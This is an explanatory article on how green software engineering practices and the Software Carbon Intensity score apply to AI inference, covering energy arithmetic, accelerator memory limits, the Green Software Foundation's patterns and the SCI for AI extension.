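# Green software engineering applied to AI systems: which practices carry over, and which hardware and model effects they miss

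## What are green software engineering and AI inference?

Green software engineering is the practice of designing, building and running software so that it causes fewer greenhouse gas emissions. These emissions come from manufacturing computers and from generating the electricity they use, much of it by burning coal and gas. A first set of eight principles for the field appeared in 2019. The Green Software Foundation, an industry body formed in 2021 that works under the Linux Foundation, revised them in 2022. The foundation also publishes a catalogue of design patterns and a scoring standard, Software Carbon Intensity (SCI), which divides a program's emissions by the useful work it does.

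The Green Software Foundation recognises only three kinds of action that reduce software emissions, which it names in the *Introduction* (2022) to its training course and defines in its *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*. Energy efficiency means using less electricity to perform the same function. Hardware efficiency means using fewer physical resources to perform it, such as fewer servers, or phones that last longer because new software still runs on them. Carbon awareness means running the same amount of computation at a time or in a region where electricity is cleaner. Singapore's IMDA, the government agency for the digital industry, has adopted the same three as its guiding principles. In *Revisiting Green Software* (2026), the Foundation widened its definition of green software to include water and waste, citing the demands of generative AI as one reason.

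### Power, energy and carbon

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and its unit is the watt, or one joule per second. Energy is power kept up over time: a machine that draws 1,000 watts for an hour has used one kilowatt-hour. Carbon (shorthand here for all greenhouse gases) depends on one thing more, the carbon intensity of the electricity, in grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Take a server that draws 200 watts for ten hours:

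200 W × 10 h = 2,000 Wh = 2 kWh

2 kWh × 345 g/kWh = 690 g

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the 345 grams as the 2024 average for the grids that supply Google's data centres. The Foundation's course chapter *Energy Efficiency* calls electricity a proxy for carbon, which works as long as the grid stays the same. The chapter *Carbon Awareness* would count the same 2 kWh as zero carbon if it came on a direct line from a wind farm.

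Data centres use electricity for cooling and power conversion as well as for servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. The Foundation's teaching example uses a PUE of 1.5, which raises the 2 kWh to 3 kWh and the 690 grams to 1,035. Google's data centres average 1.09, according to Elsworth and colleagues, so they have far less overhead to remove.

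Embodied emissions are the emissions from making, transporting and disposing of hardware. The usual method spreads them over the machine's expected life, whether or not the machine is in use. The Foundation's *Hardware Efficiency* gives the example of a server that took 4,000 kg of CO2-equivalent to build, which comes to 1,000 kg a year if the server lasts four years, or 800 kg a year if it lasts five. Ten hours of the four-year server's life account for about 1.1 kg, slightly more than the emissions from the electricity it uses in that time. These numbers are illustrative, and real machines differ widely.

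Utilisation is the share of a machine's capacity that does useful work. It matters because a computer's power does not fall in step with its load. The server in the Foundation's example draws 100 watts when idle, 180 at half load and 200 at full load. At half load it does half the work for 90 per cent of the power, so each unit of work costs 1.8 times as much electricity. Packing the work onto fewer machines saves electricity as well as hardware. (The Foundation's hardware chapter compares one full server with five at 20 per cent and treats their running emissions as equal. On its own power figures the five would draw more than 500 watts, against 200 for the one.)

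Servers often have a lot of room for such packing. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Green Software*, the opening chapter of a textbook for developers, puts average utilisation at 10 to 20 per cent in companies' own server rooms and potentially above 65 per cent in the public cloud. *Operational Efficiency*, a later chapter of the same book, describes a hypothetical case in which a programmer cuts an application's processor needs by 99 per cent but saves little electricity because the application stays on the same server.

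### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to produce an output. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, pieces that are often part of a word.

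Training a model takes weeks and then ends, whereas inference happens at every request, usually with somebody waiting for the answer. Solovyeva and Castor (2026) point out in *Towards Green AI* that developers can therefore make training carbon-aware by scheduling it for hours with cleaner electricity, but have little freedom to do this for most inference.

The electricity used for inference also adds up. Solovyeva and Castor quote estimates of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 564 megawatt-hours a day for running ChatGPT in its early months. If both are right, ChatGPT used more electricity in three days than GPT-3's training did. Both estimates are old and come from outsiders, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) has since concluded that AI's energy use has shifted "decisively from training to inference", according to a passage quoted in currentclimatedp's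 *The IEA Weighs in*.

### One request to a language model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarize a 4,000-token document, and the chatbot runs on Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. They have to be in the memory of an accelerator, a chip for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as a GPU or Google's TPU. They are loaded before the request arrives and stay there afterwards. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the leading GPU systems of 2023 had less than 150 gigabytes of memory, which makes 140 a tight fit. Operators of large models generally spread the weights over several chips.

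Inference begins with prefill, in which the accelerator processes all 4,000 prompt tokens in parallel. It uses each weight it fetches from memory for all 4,000 tokens, so reading the 140 gigabytes of weights once supports about 560 trillion operations, counting one multiplication and one addition per weight per token. The speed of the arithmetic units therefore limits how fast prefill runs.

Prefill also fills a store that the rest of the request depends on. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token draws on the tokens before it. It does so through two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which each layer of the model computes for each token. Keeping these in memory spares the model from processing the earlier tokens again, and the store that holds them is the KV cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give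 its size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last for two bytes per number. (Heads are parallel copies of the mechanism within a layer.) Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. That makes about a third of a megabyte per token, 1.3 gigabytes for the document and 42.9 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. The size of the model is a poor guide here. Llama 2 7B, with a tenth of the weights, needs 2.1 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens, because its heads do not share keys and values.

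During decoding, the accelerator writes the summary one token at a time, since each new token depends on the one before. For every token, it reads all 140 gigabytes of weights again and uses each weight once. It also reads the KV cache, which grows by one entry at each step. Decoding a 300-token summary takes about 42 trillion operations, a thirteenth of what prefill needed, but it moves 42 terabytes of weights, 300 times as much as prefill. The arithmetic units therefore spend most of their time waiting for memory.

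Patel and Singh quantify the difference with the roofline model, which compares a workload's operations per byte read with the chip's ratio of peak arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, the rate at which its memory delivers data. Arithmetic speed limits a workload above that ratio, and memory bandwidth limits one below it. When only the weights are counted, prefill in the example performs about 4,000 operations per byte. Decoding performs one, which is far below the ratio of any current data-centre accelerator.

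*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists eight memory stacks for a GPU of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, each delivering up to 1,254 gigabytes a second, or about 10 terabytes a second together. At that rate, reading the weights once takes 14 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth limits a lone user to about 70 tokens a second from one such chip, however fast its arithmetic. The bandwidth that limits decoding has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Between 2012 and 2022, by the paper's figures, the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 17-fold, while their 64-bit arithmetic speed rose 80-fold.

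There are exceptions for both prefill and decoding. Prefill has little work to do in parallel when the prompt is very short. Decoding is less limited by memory when operators batch requests, as they commonly do, because each read of the weights then serves several users. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV-cache management, also lists scheduling overhead and slow links between machines among the factors that can slow decoding.

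Memory traffic uses energy as well as time. Patel and Singh report that fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an on-chip arithmetic operation takes only a few. These figures are for chips that are long out of date, but Patel and Singh argue that the gap has not narrowed as fast as arithmetic circuits have improved.

Measurements on small models are consistent with this. Solovyeva and Castor ran ten models of 3 to 7 billion weights on an NVIDIA A10 GPU, gave them programming tasks and recorded the GPU's power ten times a second. With prompts averaging about 4,000 to 5,500 tokens and answers of up to 300, prefill used between 5 and 23 per cent of the energy and decoding used the rest. Prefill used most of the energy, 65 to 84 per cent, only when they capped the answer at ten tokens.

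The length of the prompt also affected the energy needed to generate the answer, probably because a longer prompt creates a larger cache. In CodeLlama-7B, decoding started at 5.2 joules per token after a short prompt and at 7.7 after a long one. In Phi4-4B, prompt length made little difference.

The split between the phases is less precise than such figures make it seem. An A10 draws at most 150 watts, so a 5-joule token takes at least a thirtieth of a second, and a single power reading can span three tokens. Solovyeva and Castor also measured requests one at a time, whereas a commercial service would batch them.

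### How an ordinary web request differs

By comparison, when someone requests a bank balance, a CPU, the general-purpose processor in every server, runs a few milliseconds of code, looks up a handful of records and sends back a page. The program is small, and the request uses a tiny part of the server's memory. Many unrelated programs can share the server, and a scheduler can run one while another is idle. In O'Reilly's approximation, the electricity an application needs depends on how much processor time it uses. Code that uses less processor time therefore saves electricity, provided that someone then removes a server.

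With a language model, the application developer's code matters much less, because the number of weights and tokens determines most of the work. Nobody knows the number of output tokens until the model stops generating. The weights occupy the accelerator's memory even when there are no requests. Utilisation is also harder to interpret, because an accelerator appears fully occupied in the scheduler during decoding while most of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

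The accelerator uses only part of the electricity. Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the company's production machines in May 2025 and put the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours. Accelerators used 58 per cent of that, the host machines' CPUs and memory 25 per cent, machines on standby for peaks and failures 10 per cent, and cooling and other overhead 8 per cent. The figure excludes training. The IEA reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that video generation and multi-step agent work can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

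Even so, about two-fifths of the electricity behind that median prompt went into host processors, idle machines and cooling, all of which were familiar to green software engineers in 2019. The rest went into accelerators running a model, and the question is which advice for ordinary software still applies to them.

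## What do the frameworks tell developers to do?

By 2022 tens of thousands of engineers had taken the Green Software Foundation's introductory course, and many said they understood the principles but didn't know what to change in their code. As the Foundation recounts in *Engineers know the theory but not what to change in code*, it responded with a catalogue of 50 patterns for AI, cloud and web software, which it launched that year and revised in 2026.

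A pattern is a short page of advice about one change, such as deleting unused storage. *Green Software Patterns*, the introduction to the catalogue, places patterns between principles, which are the theory, and practices, which apply a pattern to one vendor's product. Each page describes a problem and a solution, then explains how the change should affect a program's SCI score and on what assumptions. (The emissions in the score are energy times carbon intensity, plus a share of embodied emissions, and the unit of useful work is called the functional unit.)

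Anyone may propose a pattern. Under the rules in *What is a Green Software Pattern?*, one member checks the format, at least one subject expert reviews the content, the patterns team has two weeks to object, and once a quarter everyone in the Foundation gets another two weeks. This process establishes whether experts agree, but the template has no field for a measured result. Even so, according to the introduction, readers "can be confident" that any published pattern will reduce emissions. The only measurement in the Foundation's history of the catalogue is from NTT DATA, an IT company that cut a test application's emissions by about 4 per cent by sending less data.

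Readers can browse the patterns by role or by project stage (requirements, architecture, development and operations). A preview copy of the catalogue lists 21 of 50 patterns under development, mainly on web topics such as caching, compression and image delivery. The interest in roles came largely from a 2024 workshop with 11 companies, which the Foundation describes in *Green Software Patterns Catalog*. Participants, who do such jobs themselves, invented typical users and described what stood in their way. The invented chief technology officer does not know which patterns suit which applications, and so chooses badly or does nothing. The invented architect would like an SCI score but gives it little attention because it takes too long to get.

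### Patterns for ordinary software

Much of the catalogue is about keeping less hardware idle. Suppose an online shop takes 600 orders in its busiest hour and 100 in each of the other 23, and one server can process 100 an hour. To confirm every order at once, the shop needs six servers, five of which sit idle for the other 23 hours. If customers can wait for confirmation, two servers are enough, and they clear the backlog within four hours of the rush. The Foundation recommends this kind of queuing in *Queue non-urgent processing requests*, reasoning that fewer idle machines mean less electricity and less hardware to build. Queuing works only if the program that sends a request can carry on without the answer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives its customers the same advice in *Optimize software and architecture for asynchronous and scheduled jobs*, and lists buying capacity for unforeseen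 spikes among the common mistakes.

Stateless design lets a service run on a smaller machine. State is the data that a service keeps in memory or on disk, such as the contents of a shopping basket. A service with a lot of state needs a large virtual machine (a slice of a server that behaves like a whole one), even if its processor has little to do. The Foundation's *Implement stateless design* advises developers to move the state into a separate database or cache, though it still takes up memory there.

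Containers let operators fit more programs onto a server and move them more easily than virtual machines do. A container holds only a program and the few files it needs and shares its host's operating system, whereas each virtual machine runs its own. The Foundation cautions in *Containerize your workloads* that containers alone may do little for a large program that runs as a single unit, and suggests splitting it into parts that can grow and shrink separately.

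With serverless computing, the cloud provider packs many customers' code onto shared machines, starting each program when a request arrives and stopping it afterwards. The drawback is the cold start, a delay while the provider loads a program that was not running. *Use serverless cloud services* wrongly credits part of the saving to lower carbon intensity. Sharing a server doesn't change the carbon intensity of the grid's electricity, so under the Foundation's own formula the saving belongs under energy.

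Other patterns remove or switch off unused resources, because stored data occupies hardware and idle servers draw power. The 13 patterns in *Operations* include deleting old storage, removing forgotten databases and shutting down test machines outside office hours. The Foundation adds that teams need some control over deletion so that they do not lose data they still need.

Networks also use energy, so *Choose the region that is closest to users* recommends running software near the people who use it. Data on a shorter route passes through less equipment, which saves electricity and hardware. Carbon awareness can conflict with this advice, since the region with the cleanest electricity may be on another continent. AWS gives both pieces of advice to operators of high-performance computing systems. It concedes in *Region selection* that they cannot always follow both, for instance when the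 nearest region lacks the machines they want, and leaves them to find a compromise.

The pattern *Optimize impact on customer devices and equipment* concerns hardware that the developer neither owns nor pays for. If a new version of an app no longer runs on a five-year-old phone, some users will buy a new phone. The Foundation therefore asks developers to support older browsers and operating systems, and to turn off a demanding feature on old devices instead of dropping support for them. It admits that this takes time and assumes that the team has that time. AWS also recommends backward compatibility. The pattern's place in the revised catalogue is unclear, because the Foundation lists it on the role page *Software Engineer* but not among the three patterns in *Requirements*.

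### The move from training to inference

In 2024 a committee of the Foundation, with members from Accenture, Microsoft, IBM and other companies, agreed on a definition of Green AI. The *Green AI Position Paper* defines it as reducing the environmental impact of AI systems throughout their life, with standard measurements to show whether the impact is falling. The definition excludes AI safety, the social effects of AI, and the use of AI to help the environment.

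The paper divides an AI system's life into six stages: preparation, data engineering, model training, system integration, runtime operations and end of life. Preparation includes asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Inference belongs to runtime operations, where the committee recommends monitoring the use of computing resources and batching prompts. The stages follow the software, and "end of life" means taking an AI system out of service. The production and disposal of hardware have no stages of their own, although the committee lists both among the impacts that Green AI should cover. *Green AI* (2025), a systematic review from Potsdam, starts from the hardware instead. Its five phases correspond to those of life cycle assessment, the established method of adding up a product's impacts from raw materials to disposal.

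The older AI patterns were mostly about building models. The list for the *AI/ML Engineer* role includes "Select the right hardware/VM instance types for AI/ML training". Another pattern was *Use sustainable regions for AI/ML training*, and a third, *Use efficient file formats for AI/ML development*, dealt with the data for building a model. The pattern on running models on users' devices, however, was largely about inference, and *Use energy efficient AI/ML models* recommended smaller models for "development and inference". Its main example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT.

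The 2026 revision generally replaces "training" in the pattern titles with "workloads" or "training and inference". It also distinguishes providers, who build or serve models, from consumers, who use them in their own products. The new pages list several assumptions, where the older ones often gave "None", and they also list effects on cost. The Foundation has also corrected an error in the advice on regions. According to the older page, a cleaner grid reduces the energy that training uses. According to the new one, energy use stays about the same and the saving comes from lower carbon intensity.

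The Green Software Foundation now lists eleven AI patterns, two of which concern the choice of model. *Use right-sized and energy-efficient AI models* tells developers not to default to the largest model available, and to compress models where they can, for example by quantisation (storing their numbers with fewer bits). It sensibly warns that if a smaller model gives worse answers and people have to ask again, the saving per request may disappear. *Leverage pre-trained models and transfer learning* advises providers to adapt an existing model to a new task instead of training one from scratch, which reduces total emissions. The Foundation argues that this also improves the SCI score per training token, because emissions and tokens fall together, but if they fall in proportion, the score stays the same.

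Three more patterns deal with the hardware and software underneath the model. In *Select efficient accelerators and instance types for AI workloads*, the Foundation asks teams to profile their work, then run it on the most efficient chip available, and warns that an underused accelerator can cancel the gain. *Select efficient ML frameworks and inference runtimes* covers the programs that execute a model, such as ONNX Runtime or NVIDIA's TensorRT. Their efficiency varies with the chip and the task, so the Foundation wants developers to test them on their actual workload. *Optimize data storage formats for AI training and inference* expands the old advice on file formats to include retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The program searches its stored data at every request, so a good index saves computation each time.

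The largest group is about when and where the work runs:

- *Use carbon-aware scheduling and region selection for AI workloads* extends the old advice on regions to inference, and adds the choice of hour, except for inference with a user waiting. In *Use regions that consume low-carbon energy*, Google Cloud likewise finds more freedom in batch work, because its operators can predict when it has to run.
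- *Use on-demand execution for AI and agent workloads* applies serverless thinking to agents, programs in which a model works through several steps and calls on other software along the way. An agent should start when an event calls for it and stop when its task is done.
- *Run AI models at the edge* means running them on phones, sensors or local machines, which saves sending the data to a data centre. Developers have to count the embodied emissions of those devices.
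- *Optimize power consumption for edge AI inference* is for devices that run on batteries or overheat easily. Its measures include slowing the chip as it warms up.
- *Adopt serverless architecture for AI/ML workload processes* is still, in its current summary, about building models.

The eleventh pattern is to design agents that store results for reuse and skip model calls that add nothing. In separate, more detailed advice on agents, the Green Software Foundation says that smaller models can handle routine steps such as sorting and routing. Long outputs take computation when a model writes them and again whenever a later step reads them. Running agents on demand does not fix a wasteful design, and the Foundation concedes that scheduling "cannot fully compensate for poorly designed agents". It is also preparing a *Green AI Practitioner course* (2026) for people who build AI features, but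 still lists it as a pre-draft.

### Cloud providers, standards bodies and researchers

The cloud providers write for their own customers, but their general advice overlaps heavily with the Foundation's. Some overlap is expected because the two groups share people and texts. A Microsoft manager led the pattern project, and the containers pattern cites the sustainability guidance for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft labels the recommendations in that guidance with the Foundation's principles.

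AWS treats inference mainly as a choice of which machine to rent. For hardware, it advises developers to use as few machines as possible and to watch for new types, including those built for training or inference. The mistakes it lists include using only one family of machines and running memory-intensive work on a machine designed for computation. AWS wrote the second warning for cloud workloads in general, but it also applies to decoding, which is memory-intensive.

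Google Cloud has more to offer on AI. It advises customers to batch requests, and to cache at two levels. One is the KV cache inside the model. The other is a store of earlier answers, which the application can reuse when a similar prompt comes in. It also recommends compressing models and tracking the number of tokens. Its best-known advice is the "4Ms", each with an estimate of the saving:

- Model: an efficient design, such as a sparse model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, cuts computation 3 to 10 times.
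- Machine: processors built for machine learning are 2 to 5 times better than general-purpose ones.
- Mechanization: moving from a company's own server room to the cloud saves a factor of 1.4 to 2.
- Map: a location with clean electricity cuts emissions 5 to 10 times.

Multiplied together, these come to anything from 42 to 1,000. Few customers could expect such a result, because the starting point would have to be a dense model on ordinary processors in an old server room with dirty electricity. A company that already rents accelerators in the cloud has had its share of the second and third savings. The processors under "Machine" are, moreover, those optimised for training, and one of the two research works that Google cites for the 4Ms is about training. Google also sells the TPUs that it recommends first, and the guidance should be read with that in mind. (It praises cloud data centres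 for their "high" PUE, which would be a fault.)

Google's site for web developers, web.dev, gives more modest advice in *Choose a small, efficient model* (2025). Developers can prototype with a large general model to find out what counts as success, then release the product with a smaller one.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, publishes Web Sustainability Guidelines for people who design, build, host and manage websites. The Green Software Foundation places these guidelines in the layer of applications and user experience, alongside the Foundation's own patterns, and puts inference systems in a different layer. AFNOR, the French standards organisation, dealt with AI directly in its 2024 specification for frugal AI, which is for those who produce, supply and commission AI services. The specification puts need before efficiency, so an AI service can count as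 frugal only if someone has shown that a less demanding solution would not do. The Foundation's committee includes a similar question in its preparation stage, but only as something to consider.

Järvenpää and colleagues also compiled a catalogue, drawing 30 architectural tactics for machine-learning systems from 51 papers. A tactic is a design decision that serves one quality of a system, in this case energy efficiency. The S2 research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam publishes such tactics in an online archive, and many resemble the Foundation's patterns. *Use Energy-Efficient Hardware* (2023) gives Google's TPUs as an example. *Choose an energy efficient algorithm* (2023) points out that a method that uses more energy is not necessarily more accurate.

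The archive has a field for measured impact, which the Foundation's template lacks. The entry for *Consider Transfer Learning* (2023) is "unknown", and the one for the choice of algorithm is that suitable algorithms can reduce energy consumption, with no figure. The advice has a basis in research, but these entries don't show developers how much energy either tactic would save or which to try first. Researchers recognise this gap, and *Greening AI-enabled Systems with Software Engineering* (2025), which came out of a workshop with 29 participants in Lausanne, puts energy assessment and standardisation first among its five areas for further work.

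### What the advice takes for granted

Each recommendation depends on facts about the program and the machine. The Foundation states many of these conditions. The others in the table follow from its reasoning, and the most important is that someone must reuse or switch off the hardware that a change frees.

| Recommendation | Assumption about the software | Assumption about the hardware |
|---|---|---|
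| Queue non-urgent work | Nobody needs the answer at once | Operators can run fewer machines once the peak is flatter |
| Keep services stateless | State can live elsewhere, and fetching it costs little | Smaller machines are available and sufficient |
| Use containers | The program is small, or developers can split it | One machine can host many programs |
| Use serverless or on-demand execution | Work arrives as separate events, tolerates a cold start and can resume without costly recomputation | Other customers can use the machine in between |
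| Choose the region closest to users | Moving data takes a noticeable share of the energy | The nearby region has suitable machines |
| Delete unused resources | Someone knows what is still in use | Operators reuse the freed capacity or switch it off |
| Support older devices | New features work on old systems, or developers can disable them there | Old devices are powerful enough for the rest |
| Choose a right-sized model | A smaller model does the task without extra attempts | Less computation and memory traffic means less electricity |
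| Start from a pre-trained model | A suitable model exists, and its licence allows the use | Adapting it takes much less computing than training a new one |
| Select efficient accelerators | The software runs on the chip without a costly rewrite, and benchmarks resemble the real work | The chip is available and stays busy |
| Select efficient frameworks and runtimes | The model and the surrounding programs are compatible with them | The runtime supports the chip in use |
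| Use efficient data formats | Developers can convert the data without breaking other programs | Unpacking and indexing cost less than they save |
| Move work to cleaner regions or hours | The job can wait or move, and the law allows the data to move | The same kind of machine is free at that place and time |
| Run models at the edge | The model still works well when it is small enough for the device | The device has enough memory, computing capacity and power |
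| Streamline agents | The agent can skip steps, reuse results or hand steps to smaller models | Fewer calls lead to fewer running machines |

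## How is software's carbon scored, and what did the AI version change?

The Green Software Foundation wrote the method for calculating Software Carbon Intensity (SCI), the score that the foundation's patterns are meant to lower. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the method in March 2024 as ISO/IEC 21031. SCI is a rate of emissions per unit of use, so if a service halves its score while its traffic triples, its total emissions still rise.

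### The formula

Suppose a program causes C grams of emissions while it does R units of useful work. Its score is

SCI = C / R

C is the sum of operational and embodied emissions. Operational emissions are the electricity used, E, times the carbon intensity of the local grid, I. M stands for the program's share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware. Hence

SCI = ((E × I) + M) / R

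M is only a share because the hardware usually outlasts the job and often runs other programs as well. The Green Software Foundation therefore multiplies the hardware's total embodied emissions by the fraction of its life, and the fraction of its capacity, that the program reserves:

M = TE × (TiR / EL) × (RR / ToR)

The table below defines the symbols and gives example values for an AI server that one customer reserves for an hour. The server draws 8 kilowatts, and a PUE of 1.2 brings the hour's electricity to 9.6 kilowatt-hours.

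| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| E | Electricity, including the data centre's overhead | 9.6 kWh |
| I | Carbon intensity of the local grid | 350 g/kWh |
| TE | Total embodied emissions of the hardware | 5,000 kg |
| TiR | Time reserved | 1 hour |
| EL | Expected lifespan | 4 years, or 35,040 hours |
| RR | Resources reserved | 8 accelerators |
| ToR | Total resources | 8 accelerators |
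| R | Functional units | 10 million tokens written |

The calculation is then

M = 5,000,000 g × (1 / 35,040) × (8 / 8) ≈ 143 g

E × I = 9.6 kWh × 350 g/kWh = 3,360 g

SCI = (3,360 g + 143 g) / 10,000,000 tokens ≈ 0.35 g per 1,000 tokens

Embodied emissions make up about 4 per cent of the score, so keeping the server for six years instead of four would lower it by little more than 1 per cent. On a cleaner grid at 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, roughly Sweden's level, the same electricity causes 192 grams of emissions. The score falls to about 0.033 grams per 1,000 tokens, and the embodied share rises to about 43 per cent. Keeping the server for the two extra years would then lower the score as much as cutting its electricity use by a quarter.

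M can mislead an operator who is choosing between servers that already exist. Suppose an older server, with 1,000 kg of embodied emissions over the same lifespan, needs 12 kilowatt-hours to write the same 10 million tokens. On the 20-gram grid, its total is 240 + 29 = 269 grams, against 335 for the newer server. The older server gets the better score, even though running it emits 48 grams more and both servers have already been made. Noman Bashir and others called this the sunk-carbon fallacy in 2024 and recommended scheduling by operational emissions alone. Wiesner, Lannelongue and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting*, accept the objection but point out that without M, the score gives little incentive to buy or reserve less hardware. M is therefore useful for deciding what to buy or reserve, but is best left out when deciding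 where to run a job.

### Five steps to a score

The Green Software Foundation divides carbon scoring into five steps: bound, scale, define, quantify and report.

1. Bound: the team lists the components to include, such as the model server, the document database and the user's phone. Anything that contributes "significantly" has to be in, but the Foundation sets no threshold.
2. Scale: the team picks the functional unit that best describes how the service grows, here 1,000 tokens.
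3. Define: for each component, the team decides whether to measure real use or to calculate emissions from a model of typical use.
4. Quantify: the team works out a score for each component and adds them up, after converting them all to the same unit. If the database causes 0.02 grams per lookup, and an average answer has 500 tokens and needs one lookup, the database adds 0.04 grams per 1,000 tokens. The chatbot's score is then 0.39 instead of 0.35.
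5. Report: the team publishes the score with its boundary and method.

Scores for two chatbots are of little use for comparison unless their boundaries match. When a team compares one program before and after a change, the Foundation requires it to keep the unit, assumptions and method the same, but it gives teams more leeway over what to include in the boundary. It lists "Training ML models" among the things that supporting infrastructure may include, so under the original rules one company could count training in its chatbot's score while another judged it insignificant and left it out.

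Data are often missing at the fourth step, especially in the cloud. The Foundation then allows estimates and urges teams to ask their suppliers for better figures. Wiesner and colleagues surveyed 50 cloud providers in September 2026 and found that none of the ten that specialise in GPUs and high-performance computing gave customers figures for their own emissions.

### Idle servers and renewable certificates

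The Green Software Foundation counts emissions from a reserved server whether or not any requests arrive. E should cover all the hardware that the software reserves, and M depends on reserved time by definition. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs draws about 2.5 kilowatts when idle, according to Wiesner and colleagues. If the customer in the example keeps the server for a second hour with no requests, that hour uses 3 kilowatt-hours with overhead. This adds 1,050 grams on the 350-gram grid, plus another 143 grams of embodied emissions. The number of tokens is still 10 million, so the score rises by a third, from 0.35 to 0.47 grams per 1,000 tokens.

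This gives operators a reason to release servers they do not need, but for energy the rule is only a recommendation. The Foundation writes "should", whereas ISO standards use "shall" for requirements. Wiesner and colleagues count only the electricity above the idle level when they calculate SCI. They modelled three days of a language-model service on an H100 server and calculated emissions of 63 kg, compared with 100 kg in a hypothetical provider's report. Their figure leaves out 216 kilowatt-hours of idle consumption, so part of the gap comes from how they read the standard.

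Wiesner and colleagues' tests on a real AWS account are better evidence of a problem. When the machines were idle, standard estimating methods gave about twice the electricity emissions that AWS reported, and at moderate load they gave five times as much. Wiesner and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from errors in their own estimates and how much from AWS's accounting.

Many providers divide emissions among customers by hours of use or by price, so an engineer who cuts a machine's power draw may improve the software's SCI score but see no change in the provider's report. The Green Software Foundation defends this separation, arguing that engineering measurements and corporate reports serve different purposes. Wiesner and colleagues reply that companies will not hold anyone accountable for a score if improving it doesn't change the official accounts. They propose a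 "reconciled" score, which takes the difference between the provider's total and the engineers' estimates and divides it among the programs. They acknowledge that current reports are too coarse for this. In one AWS account they examined, a category named "Other" made up between 67 and 96 per cent of the emissions.

Carbon offsets and renewable-energy certificates do not lower an SCI score. A renewable-energy certificate represents a quantity of renewable electricity that a generator has fed into a grid. Under the market-based method of carbon accounting, a company that buys enough certificates can report electricity emissions close to zero, even if its servers run on a coal-heavy grid. SCI is location-based, so its carbon-intensity term, I, depends on the grid that supplies the servers. If the customer in the example covered all 9.6 kilowatt-hours with certificates, the score would still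 be 0.35.

The Green Software Foundation also excludes power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy electricity from a source such as a wind farm. This exclusion is harder to defend, because these contracts can help finance wind farms that would not otherwise exist. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on corporate accounting, treats buying clean electricity as one of the main ways companies can reduce AI emissions. The Foundation has since conceded that its exclusion of offsets is a choice of values. It is the right choice for a score meant to guide engineers, because otherwise a purchase by the finance department could hide a wasteful program.

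### What SCI for AI changed

In early 2025 the Green Software Foundation invited AI experts from more than 20 of its member organisations, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Siemens, to adapt its Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) score to AI. The Foundation's *Extending the Software Carbon Intensity specification to AI systems* describes a plan for six 90-minute sessions. According to its *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*, the group published its conclusions in July and the Foundation ratified SCI for AI in December 2025.

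SCI for AI keeps the SCI formula and adds two fixed boundaries and a list of functional units, according to the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026). The provider boundary covers planning, data collection and cleaning, training, evaluation, integration and the model's retirement. The consumer boundary covers operation: inference, the software that distributes requests among machines, storage, monitoring, the user's side of the application and the tools the model calls.

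The names are slightly misleading because the company that built a model often also runs the inference servers, which belong to the consumer boundary. A business that buys access to a model therefore has to ask the seller for most of the data behind its own score. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* calls on providers to measure and disclose both scores, which would solve this problem if providers complied.

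Consumer units depend on the type of system. For a language model the unit is a token processed, which taken literally includes the prompt. For image generators it is an image, for video a second of footage, for speech recognition a second of audio, for machine translation a character and for document analysis a page. A classifier's unit is one inference. For agents it is one execution of a workflow, however many model calls that takes, so an agent that reaches the same result in fewer steps gets a better score. (Whether a token is a sound unit is a separate dispute.)

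Providers choose one of three units: a FLOP (a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), a training token or a parameter (also called a weight). The Green Software Foundation associates these with efficient hardware and algorithms, efficient use of data and compact models respectively. All three measure what went into the model or how large it is, not how useful it is. If a developer repeats a failed training run, emissions and FLOPs both double, so the score per FLOP stays the same. The score per parameter improves if the developer makes the model larger and emissions grow more slowly than its size, even though this unit is meant to encourage compact models.

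The Foundation asks providers to distinguish gross from effective values, and for sparse models the difference is large. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each token, and its training emitted 600 tonnes, its score is 1 milligram per gross parameter or 15 milligrams per effective parameter. Someone comparing it with a dense model, where the two values are equal, needs to know which value the provider has used.

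### Where the emissions from training go

The workshop participants had wanted to treat training differently. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025) proposed that the emissions from developing a model, including testing and evaluation, should count as embodied emissions. Each use of the model would then be assigned a share of those emissions, just as each use of a server is assigned a share of the emissions from making it. The report added that this needed a clear rule for dividing the emissions, which would be harder to find than the one for hardware.

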